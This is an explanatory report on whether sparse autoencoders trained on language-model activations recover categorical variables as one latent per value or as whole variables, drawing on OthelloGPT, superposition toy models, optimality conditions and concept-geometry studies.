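# How sparse dictionaries represent categorical variables in model activations

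## Categorical variables and sparse dictionaries

Neural networks keep track of many properties that take exactly one of several values at a time. In the board game Othello, for example, each square is *empty*, *mine* (holding a disc of the player whose turn it is) or *yours* (holding a disc of the opponent). *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found all three values in the internal state of OthelloGPT, a small network trained only to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. A simple classifier applied to that state identified the value of a square with up to 99.6% accuracy. Pushing the state towards one of the values changed the network's predicted moves to fit the altered board.

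Nanda and colleagues knew what to look for and had labels to train the classifier on, but someone inspecting a large language model usually has neither. The most common tool in that situation is the sparse autoencoder, which turns the internal state at each moment into a short list of active entries from a large learned dictionary. For the square, the dictionary might contain a separate entry for each value, entries for only *mine* and *yours*, with *empty* represented by neither being active, or one entry for "occupied" and another for whose disc it is. In every case, the person reading the list has to know or guess that the entries concern the same square, because the method does not record it.

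### Sparse autoencoders

An *activation* is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one token, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or, in OthelloGPT, a move. A *feature* is a property that the model itself represents. In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects how the model expresses it. The structure can be a single direction, a plane or a curve, but most work assumes it is a direction. Barez and colleagues regard this assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

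A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that rebuilds the activations of a larger one from a few active entries of a dictionary. The usual form comes from Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*. An encoder computes a code $z$ with $m$ entries from the activation $x$, and a decoder computes a reconstruction $\hat{x}$ from the code:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + c\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\, d_i$$

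Each entry $z_i$ is a *latent*. $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a matrix of weights and $c$ is a vector of offsets. The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent is active when $z_i > 0$ and silent otherwise. The vector $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction, and $b$, the decoder bias, is a constant included in every reconstruction. A dictionary usually has many more latents than the activation has dimensions. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations. They call the latents "features", as many papers do, but this report needs separate names for latents and what the model represents, because a latent may not track anything the model represents.

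Training minimises the following loss, averaged over the activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i, \qquad \text{with } \lVert d_i \rVert_2 = 1 \text{ for every } i$$

The squared error penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The L1 penalty is the sum of the activation sizes, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the squared error. Every decoder direction must have length one because training could otherwise halve every $z_i$ and double every $d_i$, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction or increasing sparsity.

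L1 is a stand-in for L0, the number of active latents. A small change in the weights almost never changes a count, so L0 gives gradient descent nothing to follow. L1 does, at the price of shrinking the latents that ought to be active. Several designs differ mainly in how they handle this:

- **ReLU** SAEs rely on the L1 penalty to push weakly useful latents down to zero.
- **TopK** SAEs, from Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest latents for each activation.
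- **BatchTopK** SAEs, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the $B \times k$ largest latents across a batch of $B$ activations, so that one activation may use a single latent and another more than 80, and switch to a fixed threshold after training.
- **JumpReLU** SAEs, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, learn a threshold for every latent, set anything below it to zero, and penalise L0 directly with the help of an estimated gradient.

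These designs remain in use. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, chose JumpReLU for their dictionaries of the Qwen3 language models.

In all of them, a latent can add its direction to the reconstruction but cannot subtract it. None of them encodes which latents belong together. Reordering the latents, along with their directions and encoder weights, does not change the loss. If latents 12, 4,051 and 30,777 are the three states of one square, the trained SAE contains no record of that grouping.

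### One-hot codes and exclusion

A *categorical variable* is a property that takes one of $K$ mutually exclusive values at a time. Its *one-hot code* has one entry per value, and exactly one entry is active. For a board square, the code is $(1,0,0)$ for *empty*, $(0,1,0)$ for *mine*, and $(0,0,1)$ for *yours*. The code for one square is sparse, but a board of 64 squares needs 192 entries, 64 of which are active after every move. A TopK SAE with $k = 32$, a common setting, can activate only 32 latents at a time, too few to represent the whole board this way.

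Two features are *anticorrelated* when they occur together less often than they would if they were independent. Mutual exclusion is the extreme case, in which they never occur together. For example, two independent features that each occur a third of the time coincide in one case out of nine, but two entries of a one-hot code with three equally common values never do. The correlation coefficient between two entries of a one-hot code with $K$ equally common values is $-1/(K-1)$, or $-1$ for two values, $-1/2$ for three and only $-1/11$ for twelve.

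Mutual exclusion between the values of a variable is harder to detect statistically as the number of values grows, and it is hard to detect for rare values however many there are. If two values each occur on one token in a hundred and are independent, they will occur together on about one token in ten thousand, which is hard to distinguish from never without a lot of text. Many latents in a large dictionary are much rarer than one in a hundred. Latents can also exclude each other without belonging to the same variable. For example, a latent for Tamil script and a latent for hexadecimal strings may never be active on the same token, yet few people would consider them alternative values of one variable. Counting co-occurrences alone is therefore a poor way to find out which latents form a group.

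### Why K values need at most K − 1 dimensions

The geometry gives more to work with. Suppose that a network represents value $k$ of a variable by the vector $v_k$, and that the value occurs with frequency $p_k$. The mean is $\mu = \sum_k p_k v_k$. Write $u_k = v_k - \mu$ for what remains of each value vector after subtracting the mean. Because the frequencies sum to one,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k u_k = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k v_k - \mu \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k = \mu - \mu = 0.$$

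Each $u_k$ is thus a combination of the others, and the $K$ vectors together span at most $K-1$ dimensions.

Suppose $K = 2$ and the value vectors $(3,1)$ and $(1,5)$ are equally common. Their mean is $(2,3)$, and subtracting it leaves $(1,-2)$ and $(-1,2)$, which point in opposite directions. If one value is more common, the mean moves towards it along the line between the two vectors, so the remainders still point in opposite directions. For example, if $(3,1)$ occurs three times out of four, the mean is $(2.5, 2)$ and the remainders are $(0.5,-1)$ and $(-1.5,3)$. The rarer value is then three times as far from the mean as the more common one.

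For $K = 3$, take the one-hot vectors themselves, again equally common. The mean is $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$, and the remainders are

$$\left(\tfrac23,-\tfrac13,-\tfrac13\right),\quad \left(-\tfrac13,\tfrac23,-\tfrac13\right),\quad \left(-\tfrac13,-\tfrac13,\tfrac23\right).$$

The three vectors sum to zero, so they lie in a plane. Each has squared length $\tfrac23$, and each pair has dot product $-\tfrac13$, so any two are 120 degrees apart, with cosine $-\tfrac12$. In coordinates on that plane, and up to a common scale, the three points are $(1,0)$, $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and $(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, the corners of an equilateral triangle. Four values give a tetrahedron in the same way. Shapes of this kind are called *simplices*.

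Three value vectors need only one dimension if they lie on a line, for example with *empty* halfway between *yours* and *mine*. With up to two dimensions for each square, OthelloGPT's 64 squares need at most 128 of the 512 dimensions in its activations, so the board by itself would fit without squares having to share dimensions.

A variable that spans $K-1$ dimensions can need more than $K-1$ latents, depending on the decoder bias $b$. If $b$ sits at the mean, reaching both ends of the line ($K=2$) takes two latents with opposite directions, because latents cannot be negative, and reaching the corners of the triangle ($K=3$) takes three. If $b$ sits on one of the corners instead, that value needs no latent. A very common value can become a default in this way.

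### Superposition and opposite pairs

Most networks represent far more than a board and have too few dimensions to give each feature its own. The result may be *superposition*, in which a model represents more features than its activations have dimensions, along directions that are only nearly at right angles. Activity in one feature then leaks into the read-out of others, which is called interference. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis in large language models, though it has been observed in very small networks.

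*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) made that observation with networks that compress a list of feature values $x$, most of them zero, into fewer numbers $h = Wx$ and are trained to reconstruct the list as $x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$. The columns of $W$ are the feature directions. In the smallest case, with two features and one dimension, one solution is $W = (1,-1)$, which puts the features at opposite ends of a line. When only the first feature is on, with value 1, $h = 1$. The read-outs before the ReLU are 1 and $-1$, and the ReLU turns the $-1$ into a correct zero. The same happens in reverse when only the second feature is on. Negative interference therefore causes no error as long as only one feature is on at a time. When both are on with value 1, they cancel to give $h = 0$, and the network can recover neither.

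For independent features, that loss counts against the benefit of saving a dimension, but it is small when the features are rare. Two values of the same categorical variable are never on together, so the loss does not occur.

Elhage and colleagues tested how such statistics shape the arrangement by training small networks with two-dimensional activations on correlated and anticorrelated sets of features. Features in a correlated set switch on and off together. An anticorrelated set has either no active feature, with some probability, or exactly one, chosen at random. Correlated features were represented at right angles where there was room and side by side where there was less. With less room still, the network merged them into a single direction for their sum. Anticorrelated features tended to share dimensions and interfere negatively, in the extreme case by pointing in opposite directions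 along one line. The anticorrelated sets have an extra state, "none of these", which a board square lacks unless *empty* counts as that state.

An opposite pair of directions in a model's activations may represent two rival values, but it may also represent two independent features. In the same paper's best-known experiments, the features are independent, equally common and equally important, and their directions still form opposite pairs over a wide range of sparsity, as well as triangles and tetrahedra. Two, three and four values of one variable form the same shapes once their mean is removed. A triangle may therefore be one variable with three values, or three unrelated features sharing two dimensions. Elhage and colleagues suspect that some of this geometry is specific to their toy model.

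Later work gives more reason to doubt that a shape identifies the structure of the data behind it. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained similar networks on twelve features whose correlations run in a circle, changing only the number of dimensions. With fewer than six dimensions, the feature directions formed a circle. With six to ten, the directions of anticorrelated features formed opposite pairs, and with twelve, all the directions were at right angles.

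In a larger experiment, Prieto and colleagues compressed records of which of 10,000 words occur in passages of Wikipedia text. Interference between related words was partly useful, with "December" helping to restore "Christmas", and the twelve month names formed a circle. A passage often mentions both January and February, so the presence of month names is represented by twelve separate yes-or-no variables, but when a model tracks the month of a particular date, the same twelve words are the values of one categorical variable.

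### Value or variable

This leaves a disagreement about what a dictionary should recover. One view is that it should recover the individual values of a variable, with one latent for each. In OthelloGPT, the value *mine* has its own direction, and adding that direction is enough to change the model's moves, so a latent for *mine* captures something real. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that under certain conditions the training objective keeps such one-hot codes stable. On this view, researchers can group the latents into variables afterwards.

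The other answer is that the network represents the variable as a whole, as a triangle whose corners have meaning only in relation to each other. With three equally common values, the centred directions sum to zero, so switching on *mine* and *yours* together at equal strength gives the negative of the *empty* direction, which amounts to an occupied square with no owner. An ordinary SAE can produce that code. Bricken and colleagues already doubted that features have to be one-dimensional, even though their SAE assigns one direction to each latent.

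A neuron may represent neither a single value of a categorical variable nor the whole variable. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with one neuron that can only fire or stay silent, and four equally common, mutually exclusive features that each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires for one feature, the prediction loss is $\tfrac34 \ln 3$, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is $\ln 2$, about 0.7. Training on next-token prediction therefore favours a neuron that fires for "A or B", and an SAE latent representing "A or B" would describe that neuron correctly. Dorrell raises the general question of whether an SAE's odd behaviour reflects the network or comes from the SAE itself. Good reconstruction does not answer this question. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per activation could reconstruct everything perfectly and reveal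 no structure.

The disagreement matters in practice to an auditor who reads a model's internal state to check what it is doing. Suppose the variable is the attitude that a model attributes to a writer, who may support a proposal, oppose it or be neutral. The auditor has found a latent for "opposes" that is inactive on some passage. The attributed attitude may be neutral or supportive, or it may be opposition that a narrower latent represents instead, a known failure called absorption. To tell these apart, the auditor has to know which other latents represent the rest of the variable. Those who would accept separate latents for the values expect auditors to work this out after training from labels and co-occurrence counts. Those who want the dictionary to represent the variable as a whole reply that mutual exclusion between values produces only weak evidence in the counts and ambiguous evidence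 in the geometry, so an auditor who groups the latents wrongly may never notice.

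## The case for one latent per value

A dictionary with a latent for each month of the year needs only one active latent to represent the month of a date, just as it would for a variable with two values. The eleven inactive latents add nothing to the L1 penalty. If, when one latent is on, the other eleven are always off, anyone who counts activations can see that the twelve belong together, so the dictionary does not have to store the grouping.

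This gives one-hot codes a low loss, but training would move away from them if another code had a lower one. Dorrell works out the conditions under which training keeps one-hot codes.

### A condition on optimal codes

Dorrell simplifies the analysis of the L1 loss by choosing non-negative codes for each activation directly to minimise the loss, instead of computing them with an encoder. A solution is locally optimal if no small change to it lowers the loss.

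Adding a small mixture of the other latents' activity patterns to latent $k$ changes the L1 penalty and the reconstruction. The change in reconstruction depends on the cosines between $d_k$ and the other decoder directions. Latent activity cannot be negative, so if the mixture is negative on a token where latent $k$ was off, latent $k$'s activity must rise by a constant on every token, which the decoder bias absorbs. The size of that constant depends on what the other latents do while latent $k$ is off. At a local optimum, no small change of this kind lowers the total loss.

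This requirement is equivalent to a geometric one. The convex hull of a set of points consists of all their weighted averages, like the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Let $z^{(i)}$ be the code for activation $i$ and $\bar z$ the average code, and divide entry by entry. At a local optimum, every latent $k$ satisfies

$$-\cos\theta_k \in \mathrm{conv}\left\{\frac{z^{(i)}-\bar z}{\bar z} \;:\; z^{(i)}_k = 0\right\},$$

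where $\cos\theta_k$ lists the cosines between $d_k$ and every direction in the dictionary. Adding one to each entry on both sides gives a form that is easier to use:

$$1-\cos\theta_k \in \mathrm{conv}\left\{\frac{z^{(i)}}{\bar z} \;:\; z^{(i)}_k = 0\right\}.$$

The right-hand side now contains the activity of each latent relative to its own average, on the tokens where latent $k$ is silent.

Suppose a dictionary has two latents, each active with size 1 on a tenth of tokens, independently of the other. When the first is inactive, the second has a relative activity of either 0 or 10, so the hull is the interval from 0 to 10. One minus a cosine is at most 2, so the pair meets the condition at any angle. If the second latent is active only when the first is, the hull is just the point 0, and the pair meets the condition only if the two directions are identical. This is how Dorrell explains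 absorption. Dorrell also trained two-latent dictionaries on small artificial datasets with the features at various angles, and the latents mixed the features noticeably only where the condition predicted it.

### The result for a categorical variable

Suppose a variable has $K$ values, each with its own latent. Value $j$ occurs on a fraction $q_j$ of tokens, and the variable is absent on the remaining fraction $q_0$, as "kind of animal" is on tokens unrelated to animals. A latent that is active on a fraction $q_j$ of tokens, always at the same size, has a relative activity of $1/q_j$ when it is on.

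Latent $k$ is silent on two kinds of token. Where the variable is absent, all the relative activities are zero. Where it has another value $j$, entry $j$ is $1/q_j$ and the rest are zero. A weighted average that puts weight $w_j$ on value $j$ therefore has $w_j/q_j$ as its entry $j$. For this to equal $1-\cos\theta_{kj}$, the weight must be

$$w_j = q_j\,(1-\cos\theta_{kj}).$$

These weights are never negative. Tokens where the variable is absent can take up whatever weight is left over, so the only remaining requirement is that the others do not add up to more than one. If $q_0 > 0$, the one-hot code meets the condition exactly when, for every $k$,

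$$\sum_{j\neq k} q_j\,(1-\cos\theta_{kj}) \le 1.$$

If the directions are at right angles, every cosine is zero and the sum is $1-q_0-q_k$, which is always below one. Angles under 90 degrees make the sum smaller, so the code can fail only if some angles are over 90 degrees. Those angles at most double each term, because $1-\cos\theta_{kj}$ is at most 2. If the variable is absent at least half the time, the frequencies of its values add up to at most one half, so the doubled sum is at most one and the code passes whatever the angles are.

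Most cases can pass with an absence rate $q_0$ below one half. The code passes in every geometry exactly when $q_0$ plus the frequency of the rarest value is at least one half. For equally common values, this means an absence rate of at least $(K-2)/(2(K-1))$, which is a quarter for three values and about 0.45 for twelve. If equally common values lie at the corners of a regular simplex, the code passes at any absence rate, because each cosine is $-1/(K-1)$ and the sum is $1-q_0$.

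| Frequencies of the values | Directions | Largest sum | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | right angles | 0.4 | yes |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | regular triangle | 0.6 | yes |
| 0.6, 0.2 | right angles | 0.6 | yes |
| 0.6, 0.2 | opposite | 1.2 | no |

The failure in the last row can be checked by placing the common value at $+1$ on a line, the rare value at $-1$ and absence at 0. With the decoder bias at 0 and one latent per value, the average L1 penalty is $0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8$. If the bias moves to $+1$, the common value needs no active latent, absence needs an activity of 1 and the rare value needs an activity of 2. The average penalty falls to $0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6$ with the same perfect reconstruction, but the remaining latent no longer represents the rare value alone, because it is also active whenever the variable is absent.

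The result applies more widely for two reasons. First, its cosines are those of the learned dictionary, which match the angles in the model's activations only when the L1 penalty is weak. A stronger penalty mixes exclusive values slightly, but the sum for values at right angles is strictly below one, which leaves room for some mixing. Second, the values do not have to be perfectly exclusive. Dorrell proves a similar sufficient condition for features that sometimes overlap, provided that each is sometimes active alone and that sometimes none is active. A model that occasionally represents two values at once, perhaps because it is unsure, therefore need not disrupt the code.

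The case for one latent per value is therefore good when a variable is relevant to only a minority of tokens. Many properties of text are like this, including the month of a date and the attitude of a writer.

### Variables that are never absent

If the variable always has a value, as a board square does, there are no tokens without a value to take up spare weight, so the sum must equal exactly one. For orthogonal directions the sum is $1-q_k$, so the code fails. Dorrell shows that it also fails if the directions are positively aligned.

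Some one-hot codes survive. If the sum equals one for every $k$, rearranging it gives $d_k \cdot \sum_j q_j d_j = 0$ for every $k$, which is only possible if

$$\sum_{j=1}^{K} q_j\, d_j = 0.$$

At a local optimum with one latent per value, the decoder directions, weighted by how common their values are, must sum to zero. With three equally common values, this happens when the directions point from the center of an equilateral triangle to its corners. If one value is more common than all the others combined, the other directions cannot cancel its direction even if they all point the opposite way, so no local optimum has a latent for every value.

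### From ideal codes to trained encoders

The condition is necessary for a local optimum but does not guarantee one. Another arrangement may also have a lower loss. In a very wide dictionary, for example, Dorrell finds a global optimum with a separate latent for each direction in which the data lie. The analysis covers only the L1 objective, so it does not directly apply to TopK or JumpReLU SAEs.

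The free codes are a bigger idealisation. In an optimal code, each latent responds to how well it matches the activation after the contributions of the other active latents are subtracted. A standard encoder computes all the latents in one step, so it cannot do this subtraction. One step is still enough if no two decoder directions have a positive dot product, which is true for the values of one variable when their directions are at right angles or form a regular simplex. This condition cannot hold for a whole dictionary, since at most $2n$ directions in $n$ dimensions can satisfy it. GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, has 768-dimensional activations, which allow at most 1,536 such directions, while the SAE that Dorrell tested on it has 24,576 latents.

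That SAE still passed the test. Dorrell checked all 14 million ordered pairs among the 3,700 latents that were active on more than 0.5% of 65,024 tokens from OpenWebText, the collection of web pages used to train the SAE, and found no violations. For most pairs, though, the test is very easy to pass. A latent that is active on 5% of tokens has a relative activity of about 20 when it is on, and no pair requires a value above 2 to pass. The pair therefore passes if the latent reaches a tenth of its usual size on just one token where the other latent is inactive.

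A categorical variable has to be tested on all its values together, because each term of the sum may be small while the total is too large. Dorrell ran joint tests for only 25 latents, picking those closest to failing and testing each with up to 100 others. None failed on English text. This result is compatible with an SAE with many one-hot codes, but it does not identify any. An SAE whose latents did not match the model's features could also pass.

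### Theorems about recovering the true features

Dorrell's condition concerns the codes that an optimal dictionary can contain. Other researchers start from known features and test whether an SAE recovers them. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) begins with an example in which it does not. Three features have the directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, and activations of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The second and third largely cancel, so an SAE that uses these same directions recovers 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which makes the strongest feature look weaker than the first.

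Cui and colleagues then prove that the problem goes away when features are extremely rare. They assume that each feature is active independently with the same small probability, that no two directions have a positive dot product, and that the encoder and decoder share their weights, with no bias and no L1 penalty. As the probability approaches zero, almost every activation that contains any feature contains exactly one, and the SAE with the lowest reconstruction error recovers all the features. They also prove that this solution is unique, up to reordering, when there are as many latents as features.

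The values of a categorical variable are not independent, so the theorem does not formally cover them. But the proof of recovery uses rarity only to ensure that features appear one at a time. A single categorical variable meets this condition however common its values are, because it takes only one value at a time. The condition fails for a language model's full activation, which represents many variables on the same token, so values of different variables appear together.

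In *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) allow the encoder and decoder to have separate weights, as most SAEs do. They approximate the reconstruction loss by counting only inputs with a single active feature, which is exact for one categorical variable. Dorrell cites them as showing that only dictionaries that recover the true features minimise this loss. They described the global minima this way in the first version of the paper, but in the revised version they state that a dictionary can reach zero loss without recovering any true feature.

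Suppose two mutually exclusive values have the directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. An SAE with decoder directions $(\tfrac23,-\tfrac13)$ and $(-\tfrac13,\tfrac23)$ can reconstruct both perfectly by giving the first value the code $(2,1)$ and the second the code $(1,2)$, so both latents are active for both values. Exclusivity in the data is therefore not enough to produce a one-hot code, and the pressure toward one has to come from the sparsity term. When the decoder directions are rescaled to length one and the code is rescaled to match, its L1 penalty is more than twice that of the one-hot code. A TopK SAE with $k=1$ could not produce this code at all.

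Training can also get stuck. Tang and colleagues describe a TopK SAE with $k=1$ in which one latent responds to two features and the other never activates. The first latent's direction settles on a weighted average of the two features, and no small change to it reduces the loss. If the two features are values of one variable, this latent represents "A or B". Reinitialising dead latents during training can help, and it lowered the final loss of an SAE that Tang and colleagues trained on Llama 3.1 8B.

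They also tested recovery on artificial data with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, each active 1% of the time. They counted a feature as found if some latent's encoder weights had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with it. TopK SAEs found 84.9% of the features. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty found none, and their best matches had an average cosine similarity of only 0.205. Encoder weights can differ from decoder directions for good reasons, so the ReLU result may exaggerate the failure. Still, Dorrell's result holds for the L1 objective, and this experiment is weak evidence that training reaches that objective's optimum.

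A guarantee for the training process would close that gap. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) prove one for a modified procedure that adjusts each latent's bias to control how often it activates. The procedure recovers every feature when the data follow their statistical model, in which each activation is a sparse, non-negative mixture of unknown features. The practical version divides latents into groups with target frequencies that start at around 0.1 and halve from one group to the next. A value that occurs on a third of tokens is more frequent than any target, so the procedure depends on a lower limit on the bias to keep that value's latent from becoming permanently inactive.

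### Reading the variable off the latents

If training succeeds and every value has a latent, we still have to find out which latents form a variable. Two independent latents that are each active on a fraction $p$ of $n$ tokens should be active together on about $np^2$ of them, and the probability that they are never active together is roughly $e^{-np^2}$. Ruling out chance at the 5% level requires an $np^2$ of about 3, which takes 30,000 tokens for $p = 0.01$ and 3 million for $p = 0.001$. Screening all of the nearly 7 million pairs among 3,700 latents raises the required $np^2$ to about 19, or 190,000 and 19 million tokens respectively. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the real numbers are higher, but SAEs are often trained on billions of tokens. That is enough text to establish that latents are mutually exclusive, except for the rarest ones.

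However, the counts are reliable only if the codes are. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that, for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well but activate different latents on some inputs. Two training runs could therefore learn the same direction for each value but differ in which latents are mutually exclusive.

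Nelson and colleagues also prove that codes are nearly unique if the dictionary roughly preserves the length of any combination of latents drawn from two observed codes. Two exclusive values with opposite directions violate this condition, because their latents appear in different codes and their directions add up to zero. For $K$ values in a regular simplex, the squared length can be off by a fraction $1/(K-1)$, which is 100% for two values, 50% for three and about 9% for twelve. The guarantee is therefore weakest for variables with few values. Their codes may still be stable without it, since an L1 penalty on non-negative codes discourages activating two opposite latents together.

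Exclusivity can also come from the text rather than the model. In the GPT-2 SAE, Dorrell found a latent for foreign words in English text and several latents for ordinary English grammar. In a sample of 130,000 OpenWebText tokens, one of the grammar latents was active 626 times, never together with the foreign-word latent. On French or German Wikipedia, the foreign-word latent was active so widely that such grammar latents fired only where it was also active. SAE training can also make latents exclusive when the model's features are not, as when absorption keeps a general latent inactive wherever a more specific one is active.

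A variable that always has a value is easier to detect, because exactly one of its latents is active on every token and their frequencies add up to one. Latents that are merely mutually exclusive need not meet this condition. But the condition requires a latent for every value, and the L1 objective does not give one to a value that is more common than the rest combined. The theory best supports one-hot codes for variables that are often absent. The latent frequencies of such a variable add up to $1-q_0$, where $q_0$ is the fraction of tokens on which it is absent. An auditor who has not yet found the variable does not know $q_0$, and so does not know what total to look for.

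## The case for recovering whole variables

On the opposing view, the dictionary should contain the variable itself, so the auditor should not have to search for a total. A network can use a variable in the same way whatever its value. For example, an attention head that retrieves the previous token reads it from the activation with the same weights whether the token is "the" or "under", so "retrieve the previous token" describes this step on every input. A description built from separate latents needs an entry for every token in the vocabulary, and different entries are active on different inputs. For this reason, *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) proposes describing a network's computation in terms of subspaces that each hold one variable.

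The values also depend on one another. A latent for "neutral" means one thing if the alternatives are "supports" and "opposes", and another if they are "angry" and "pleased". The centred value vectors, weighted by frequency, sum to zero, so a change in how common one value is shifts all of them. Changing "opposes" to "supports" in a running model requires removing one direction and adding another, and a latent for "supports" does not specify which direction to remove.

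All this assumes that networks represent a variable's values together in a form some method could find, and the evidence for that is uneven.

### Value vectors as corners

The best-known geometric claim comes from Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. It concerns the last step of a language model, which turns the final activation $\lambda$ into probabilities for the next token. Every token $y$ has an *unembedding vector* $\gamma(y)$, and the odds between two tokens depend on the difference between their vectors:

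$$\log\frac{P(y_1)}{P(y_0)} = \lambda\cdot\big(\gamma(y_1)-\gamma(y_0)\big).$$

In this framework, a direction represents "animal" if adding it to $\lambda$ makes animal words more likely and changes nothing else, including the odds between one animal and another. All animal words must then have the same dot product with the direction, since otherwise adding it would favour some animals over others. All other words must also share a dot product, which a suitable choice of origin sets to zero. The difference between the two dot products gives the direction a length, so the vectors for different values can be meaningfully subtracted. For example, adding the "bird" vector minus the "mammal" vector to $\lambda$ switches the output from mammals to birds. The variable is represented by the convex hull of its value vectors, a polytope with one value at each corner.

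Park and colleagues' poster, *Geometry of Categorical & Hierarchical Concepts in LLMs*, gives a condition for the polytope to be a simplex, which is that the model can produce every probability distribution over the values. The condition fails, for example, if each value has one token and the vector for "neutral" lies halfway between those for "supports" and "opposes". Its dot product with $\lambda$ is then always the average of theirs, so "neutral" can never be the most likely of the three.

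Similar reasoning applies to hierarchies. Switching from birds to mammals should not change the odds that the next word is an animal, so the difference between the "bird" and "mammal" vectors must be orthogonal to the "animal" vector. The "bird" vector is then the "animal" vector plus an orthogonal remainder. A latent that points along the "bird" vector represents the parent concept "animal" as well as the value "bird", and only the remainder distinguishes birds from other animals.

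Park and colleagues tested this on the models Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B with 593 noun and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. For each concept, they estimated a vector from 70% of the words and projected the other 30% onto it. Under the theory, the projection should be 1 for words that belong to the concept and 0 for words that do not. For most noun concepts in Gemma, the held-out words came out close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they randomly shuffled the unembedding vectors, the held-out words also came out close to 0. Adding the difference between two parent concepts' vectors to the final activation shifted the odds between their words but did not change the odds within a child concept.

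These tests support the existence of value vectors, but they don't show that the simplex is meaningful. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a LessWrong post, repeated the analysis and found that five nonsense categories, each a list of about 100 unrelated objects, also formed a simplex. Animal categories formed one even in an untrained, random unembedding matrix.

The post traces this to *whitening*, a rescaling that Park and colleagues apply before they measure angles. Whitening gives the token vectors equal variance in every direction. In a model with at least as many dimensions as tokens, it could make all of them orthogonal. Suppose six token vectors of length one are orthogonal, and any three of them form an invented category. The average of those three has a dot product of $\tfrac13$ with each member and 0 with each of the others, as the definition of a value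 vector requires. The average is also orthogonal to the difference between it and any member, so the hierarchy result holds as well. Gemma-2B has about 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so its vectors cannot all be orthogonal, but two random directions in 2,048 dimensions are nearly orthogonal, with a cosine typically only about 0.02 in size.

In a reply, Park, the paper's first author, conceded that the original experiments lacked baselines and described those in the second version. The orthogonality disappeared with randomly chosen parents. It remained at first with shuffled vectors, because a parent's word list includes its children's lists. When the parent and child vectors came from separate words, it disappeared for shuffled vectors and remained for the real ones. This is a good answer on hierarchy. On the simplex, Park replied that the polytope follows from the definition of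 a value vector. Any three points that are not on a line form a triangle, so here too the shape does not identify a variable. A more specific prediction is that words cluster tightly at the corners, but Park reports that real words are somewhat dispersed around them.

The theory also covers only the output layer, while most SAEs are trained on earlier layers. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, study intermediate layers, where they learn linear maps from the representation of a child concept to that of its parent. These maps relate one level of a hierarchy to another, so they don't show how alternative values are arranged within a level.

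### Geometry from word counts

Even the hierarchy result may not reflect anything the model does with hierarchies. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) derive the same geometry from how often words appear near each other. Their starting point is that co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with the distance between words in WordNet.

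A reduced version with four words shows the mechanism. Take "bird", "fish", "flower" and "tree", and write down how far each pair's co-occurrence exceeds chance. Let $a$ be the value for a word with itself, $s$ for words in the same branch and $c$ for words in different branches, with $a > s > c > 0$:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix} a&s&c&c\\ s&a&c&c\\ c&c&a&s\\ c&c&s&a\end{pmatrix}$$

Word2vec, an early method for turning words into vectors, in effect builds them from the leading eigenvectors of such a matrix. Here the first eigenvector is $(1,1,1,1)$, with eigenvalue $a+s+2c$, and has the same entry for every word. The next is $(1,1,-1,-1)$, with eigenvalue $a+s-2c$, and separates animals from plants. The last two, $(1,-1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1,-1)$, share the eigenvalue $a-s$ and separate bird from fish and flower from tree. The broad distinction has a larger eigenvalue than the fine ones because $s >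 c$. The bird-fish contrast is at right angles to the animal-plant contrast even though no language model is involved.

Nava and Wyart prove the general result for binary trees and test it on trees of 15 words sampled from WordNet. The leading directions of both word2vec vectors and Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors matched the prediction much better than they did after the words were shuffled. Vectors built from the fitted decay curve alone also reproduced the near-orthogonality that Park and colleagues measured. Nava and Wyart conclude that this organisation may be useful to a model but does not arise because it is useful.

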